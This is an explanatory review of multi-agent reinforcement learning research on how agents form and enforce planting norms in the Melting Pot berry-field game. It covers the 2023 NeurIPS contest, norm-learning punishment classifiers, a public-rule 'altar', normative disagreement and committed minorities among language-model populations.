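*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, a major machine learning meeting. Teams had to submit agents for four games: the berry field, Clean Up, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and Territory, in which players claim walls and can break into each other's rooms. A starter kit connected the games to RLlib, a reinforcement learning library. It also shrank each agent's view from 88 by 88 pixels to 11 by 11, which sped up training without a significant loss in performance.

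Teams could practise on the public scenarios, including the three berry field scenarios from version 2.0. The final ranking used 51 new scenarios across the four games, with 80 episodes each. The organisers scaled the scores so that 1 matched the best earlier baseline, then averaged them. Of the 23 teams that reached the final, eight scored above 1.

The entries seem to have struggled with the berry field. Trivedi and colleagues plotted the scores for each game and used a statistical model to estimate how good eight of the entries were at each. All eight had low estimated ability on the berry field, and the best of them at this game did poorly in the contest overall. The winner didn't need to be good at this game because the ranking averaged across games, and the organisers concluded that they should have ranked the teams on each game separately.

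The winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand. In the berry field, an agent walked to the nearest ripe berry. If it saw none, it turned the nearest non-red plant red. It zapped any green player that came within range on the way, and kept out of the strangers' line of fire. The team also prepared a version that favoured green. Another team's handwritten agents always planted red, but those that preferred green went to green berries first when they wanted to eat.

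Teams that trained their agents often chose the colour for them too. One team gave a reward of 1 for eating any berry, 1 for planting red and 1 for eliminating a player that planted another colour. The agents zapped too often, so the team cut the reward for eliminating players to 0.5 and raised the reward for eating to 1.25. When the agents trained only with each other, they eventually all planted red and forgot to use zapping as a punishment, so the team added players that acted at random for them to punish. Another team rewarded planting red and penalised turning red plants into other colours. It would have preferred to reward whichever colour was ahead, but ran out of time.

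In all four designs, people chose the colour before the agents started playing. Red was a sensible choice, since most or all of the focal players in the public scenarios preferred it. But good results from these entries are little evidence of whether agents can reach a convention themselves.

A fifth team wanted its agents to recognise each other so that they wouldn't zap one another. The agents were supposed to turn blue once the field was uniform, because few others would be that colour. But the team mixed up the codes for red and blue, discovered the mistake on the last day, and did badly in this game.

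Telling friends from strangers also helped in the other games, often at the strangers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the background players with low rewards, and that the handwritten agents were the worst in this respect. In one Territory episode, two focal agents eliminated the only stranger and then shared the territory, which the scoring rewarded. The organisers recommended judging future entries by several measures of welfare, and planned to run the next contest on a different platform, Concordia, with agents built on language models.

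### Ability profiles

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated the social abilities of the contest entries. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 scenarios by the social abilities it called for, such as following a convention or returning favours. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these labels and fitted a model to each entry's scores. The model predicts a score between 0 and 1 by multiplying seven numbers, one for each ability. If the scenario requires the ability, the number is the entry's estimated level of that ability. Otherwise, it is a general base rate.

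The ranking can mislead, as shown by the estimates for one of the winning team's entries and one from the lower-ranked Team 5. The last two rows come from multiplying out the model.

| | Winning team | Team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Following conventions | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Predicted score when a scenario requires none of the seven abilities | 0.29 | 0.22 |
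| Predicted score when it requires both conventions and reciprocity | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The winner is ahead in scenarios that make no social demands and behind in those where both of these abilities matter. Tešić and colleagues found a similar pattern more widely. Higher-ranked entries tended to have higher base rates, while some lower-ranked ones were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. They suspect that several leading teams, including some that trained their agents, had specialised in situations where cooperation brought little advantage.

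The analysis pools all four games without allowing for differences between them. If many of the scenarios that call for following a convention come from a game that an entry plays badly for other reasons, the model will attribute the entry's low scores there to a weakness in following conventions. Some abilities are also labelled in only a handful of scenarios. The profiles are therefore better evidence about the contest's scoring than about how any entry behaved in the berry field.

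## Norms, public rules and other uses in cooperative AI

In the Melting Pot contest, people chose the colour in advance. A designer whose agents will share a world with agents built by others can't do that, and needs a way to help agents with opposed tastes agree on a colour and keep planting. Punishment could do both if the agents punish players that plant the wrong colour and players that eat without planting. But the agents would first have to agree on what to punish. Researchers have tried two ways they might learn this in the berry field, by watching whom the others punish and by reading a public rule.

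### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky and colleagues built an agent that is motivated to punish whatever its group punishes. The design depends on punishments being public. Agents can't see each other's rewards or networks, but each receives a record of every time one agent could have zapped another. The record includes what the first agent saw and whether it fired. A zap counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this record to a shared database of drivers honking at each other. Companies could contribute to such a database without revealing their cars' reward functions, and human drivers could take part too.

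Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a neural network separate from the one that controls its behaviour. The classifier receives the image an agent saw just before it had the chance to zap, and estimates the probability p that it fired. One image can be enough because players wear the colour they last planted, or grey if they have eaten since. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for a single occasion is

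−z log p − (1 − z) log(1 − p),

where z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it held fire. Confident mistakes cost the most.

Vinitsky and colleagues sample 32 zaps and 1,024 occasions without a zap from each batch of experience, and give the two groups equal weight. The classifier's output therefore exceeds 0.5 in any situation where agents zap more often than average, even if they rarely zap there. Suppose agents meet grey and red players equally often, and zap grey ones 3 percent of the time and red ones 1 percent. An ideal classifier would give 0.60 for grey players and 0.33 for red ones.

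In the berry field, this estimate affects an agent's reward for zapping. The agent receives a bonus of 0.2 for a zap if its classifier's estimate is at least 0.5, and loses 0.4 if the estimate is lower. Not zapping brings no bonus or penalty. In the example, agents gain by zapping grey players and lose by zapping red ones, so a slight tendency that arose by chance grows into a consistent practice. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. The bonus is only a fifth of the reward for an ordinary berry, but a player hit twice within 50 steps loses 10, so players have good reason to plant the colour that doesn't get them zapped.

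Judging players by their appearance caused a problem during development. In a nearly uniform field, players had few plants left to recolour, so those that had eaten stayed grey and looked like free riders. They learned to recolour berries rapidly to avoid this. Vinitsky and colleagues fixed the problem by setting the chance of turning grey after a meal to 1 minus the monoculture fraction. In a field that is 90 percent red, a player that eats keeps its colour nine times out of ten.

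### Results in the berry field

Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary learners over 20 runs of the game. The game used the colours and tastes of *Melting Pot 2.0*, with a linear ripening rule.

The norm-learning agents raised the average monoculture fraction to just above 0.5 and earned more than the ordinary learners, even after subtracting the penalties from being zapped. That average is a modest achievement. Under the straight-line rule, the field's maximum yield is proportional to the sum of the squared colour shares, so a field that is half red, a quarter green and a quarter blue can yield 12.5 percent more berries than an even mixture, while a monoculture can yield three times as many as the even mixture. Some runs came close to a monoculture and stayed there, but one fell back into complete free riding.

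Many runs drifted towards blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish free riders, the classifiers learn to label blue planters as approved, and the habit becomes fixed. The mechanism helps agents agree on a colour but does not steer them towards one they prefer. The average player still earns more than twice as much from a blue monoculture as from an even mixture. But like a field of the fifth colour in the 2020 game, a blue field is not Pareto optimal, because a red field would be better for the agents that prefer red and no worse for those that prefer green.

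Vinitsky and colleagues ran three further tests of the design in a faster game, a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution in which the agents must concentrate on removing one. Each test had ten runs.

| Change to the agent | Effect in Clean Up |
|---|---|
| The classifier never stops learning | Rewards rise sharply, then collapse |
| Each agent learns only from punishments it observed itself | Better than ordinary learners, but worse than with public punishments |
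| The bonus and the penalty for zapping are equal | Slightly lower rewards, still better than ordinary learners |

The collapse in the first test is the most troubling result. In the main experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues froze the classifiers partway through training, after 50 million steps according to the main text or 100 million according to the appendix. They suspect that a classifier forgets what was wrong with a behaviour once punishment has made it rare, or that it learns from stray zaps at cooperative agents. Either way, the researchers had to decide when the classifiers should stop learning. In a population whose circumstances keep changing, there would be no obvious time to stop.

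### Why punishment helped this time

In the 2020 experiments, agents agreed more when Köster and colleagues disabled the zapping beam. The later game has a harsher beam and makes free riders easier to spot. These changes can't explain why the norm-learning agents did better than the ordinary learners, because both had the same beam and the same visible colours. Both also zapped about equally often.

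The agents differed in whom they zapped. In 2020, agents had reason to zap competitors of any colour, so players learned little about what to plant from being zapped. The norm-learning agents zapped grey players, and players planting the second most common colour, more than those planting the leading one. A player could therefore reduce its risk by joining the majority. Vinitsky and colleagues' results show that well-aimed punishment works better than poorly aimed punishment. They did not test a field without the beam, so their results don't show whether well-aimed punishment works better than none.

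Punishment can also fail to increase cooperation among language models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* includes a game in which four agents contribute to a common pool and can pay to reduce each other's earnings. People usually contribute more when they have this option. Four of the nine models contributed less by the final round, and the models that spent the most on punishment had the largest falls in contributions.

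### A public rule

Vinitsky and colleagues left the choice of norm to chance. *Altared Environments* (2024) instead puts a classification institution in the field, a public source that declares which behaviour is punishable. The idea comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In their account of law, a chief, a council of elders or a court can classify behaviour while ordinary people do the punishing.

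The institution here is an altar, a patch of three by three squares in the middle of the field. It shows the approved colour, and an agent that steps on it keeps the image in a memory slot. Sixteen agents, eight preferring red and eight green, trained independently under three conditions. In all three, a zapped agent lost 10 points of reward.

| | No rule | Hidden rule | Altar |
|---|---|---|---|
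| What agents can see | No approved colour | No approved colour | Red, after visiting the altar |
| Zapper's payoff for hitting a red player | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Zapper's payoff for hitting any other player | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| Field halfway through an episode | No colour takes over | Over 95 percent red | Over 95 percent red |
| Reward from berries, minus penalties for being zapped | Lowest | Higher | Highest |

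Under both rules, the agents learned to avoid zapping red players. With the hidden rule, they largely stopped punishing anyone, and several still ate without planting or planted other colours. With the altar, correct punishments kept increasing and more agents planted red. The altar group also had a higher monoculture fraction at each stage of training shown in the paper.

In the two rule conditions, a correct zap earns as much as ten ordinary berries. Under the Melting Pot rules, 15 correct zaps would earn about as much as the most a red lover could harvest in an episode. The agents in the first condition had neither a rule nor this reward, so their failure doesn't show that groups need a rule. They may have failed only because enforcement wasn't rewarded.

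The payment may also account for some of the rise in correct punishments. Players sometimes turn grey after eating, so anyone can earn 10 by zapping even a consistent red planter before it plants again. But the reward comparison excludes the zappers' earnings and includes the targets' losses, and the altar group still scored higher, so its extra berries must have outweighed any extra penalties.

The altar and the hidden rule have the same payoffs, so comparing them isolates the effect of seeing the rule. It is less clear why seeing it helped. The approved colour was always red, so an agent could learn to spare red players from its payoffs alone. *Altared Environments* conjectures that seeing the altar helps agents connect these payoffs with the norm. Changing the colour between episodes would test this, because only agents that had learned to read the altar could adjust at once. The paper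 leaves such changes to future work, so the experiment does not yet show that agents can find out what a public rule is and act on it.

### Who chooses the rule

*Altared Environments* criticises building particular values into AI systems, partly because developers lack the legitimacy to choose them. In its experiment, however, the researchers chose red and set up the rewards that enforced it. Half the agents would have preferred green but could not contest or amend the rule. An altar puts the chosen values in the agents' surroundings rather than in the agents themselves, which makes the choice easier to see and perhaps easier to change, but somebody still has to make it.

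The agents would probably have followed a worse rule too. If the altar had shown blue, zapping anyone who wasn't blue would have earned the same reward, and planting red would have been just as risky. The norm-learning agents often settled on blue without any instruction. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that a "silly rule" against eating a harmless berry even raised overall rewards in a different foraging game. It gave agents more practice at punishing, which helped them enforce a useful rule against eating a poisonous berry.

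### Working out which authority counts

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) studies a newcomer that has to work out which authority a community obeys. The newcomer runs on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and joins a village called Skymeadow, where the other villagers follow fixed scripts. At each step, one or more chieftains announce which of five fruits to harvest, and the villagers criticise anyone who goes against their custom.

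Before acting, the newcomer queries the language model about whether the community would criticise a possible action, and whether each chieftain would. The newcomer weights each chieftain by how well that chieftain's rulings match the community's reactions, using the weighted majority algorithm, a standard method for learning which of several advisers to trust.

In one experiment, the only chieftain called for apples and the villagers ignored the advice. The newcomer sometimes picked apples when it had one villager to learn from, but almost never when it had five. Even with five villagers, an agent without the module picked many. In another experiment, the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains. The newcomer followed that chieftain in at least 90 percent of its harvests, while the agent without the module often failed to. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting three times.

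The orchard game differs greatly from Allelopathic Harvest. The researchers told the agents that the community does better if everyone harvests the same fruit, but did not build that benefit into the game. Nobody has to plant, and the villagers have already agreed on a fruit. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can recognise an existing norm, which is useful for a visitor but doesn't help a divided group create one. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) also introduces learners to experienced agents. Its game combines parts of three other Melting Pot games, and its learners start out doubting that any norms exist.

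### When agents disagree about fairness

All these designs treat anyone who departs from the norm as an offender. But a player planting green in a mostly red field may be acting on a different and equally defensible idea of what the group should do. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, argue that agents need to distinguish this kind of disagreement from an offence.

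They start from Bach or Stravinsky. In its usual form, the two people can toss a coin, which gives both the same expected payoff and so would satisfy any impartial standard. If Bach instead gives them 4 and 1 while Stravinsky gives them 2 each, Bach has the higher total, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off person. Tossing a coin gives expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two, another standard that economists use. Two companies could each train an agent to be fair by a different one of these standards and find that their agents can't cooperate.

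The same difficulty arises in the berry field when its groups are unequal. In the 2020 population, 11 agents preferred red and groups of 5, 4 and 4 preferred other colours. A red monoculture gives the highest total reward, with 11 agents getting 2 per berry and the other 13 getting 1. Choosing one of the four favoured colours at random for each episode would give every agent an expected 1.25 per berry. If every agent ate one berry, the expected total would fall from 35 to 30, but the 13 would be better off on average. An altar showing red would enforce the red monoculture without the agents ever having considered the random choice.

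Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents separately and then had them play together. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the uneven Bach or Stravinsky, they did somewhat worse when they had trained on the same standard and much worse when they had trained on different ones. In a coin-collecting game, some agents mistook a partner's different standard for cheating and punished it.

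To address this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. If a partner seems to follow a different standard, the agent picks again from its own list, and it punishes only behavior that no standard on its list would justify. Cooperation then broke down only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. However, if one agent accepts either standard and its partner accepts only the one it prefers, the partner gets its way every time. Designers therefore have a reason to make their agents inflexible, and if both do so, the original problem returns.

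### Committed minorities among language models

Stubborn agents can also overturn an existing convention. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play a naming game like the one described earlier, with a committed minority trying to replace an agreed name. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and the names, and one population abandoned its weaker name without any committed agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found a similar asymmetry within a single model, where 3 percent could replace one word with another but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. They also found that a smaller minority could sometimes succeed by first moving the population to a third word. The thresholds of 20 percent or more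 in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* fall within this range, as does the figure of about 25 percent from a laboratory experiment with people. None of these numbers applies directly to the berry field. Every name in these games earns the same reward and carries no penalty, so the players have no opposed interests and no planting to avoid. The committed agents also never adapt, and they try to replace an established convention, whereas the large groups in the 2020 experiments were learning to create one. The closest test in the berry field is the Melting Pot scenario with two outsiders among fourteen residents, a minority of 12.5 percent.
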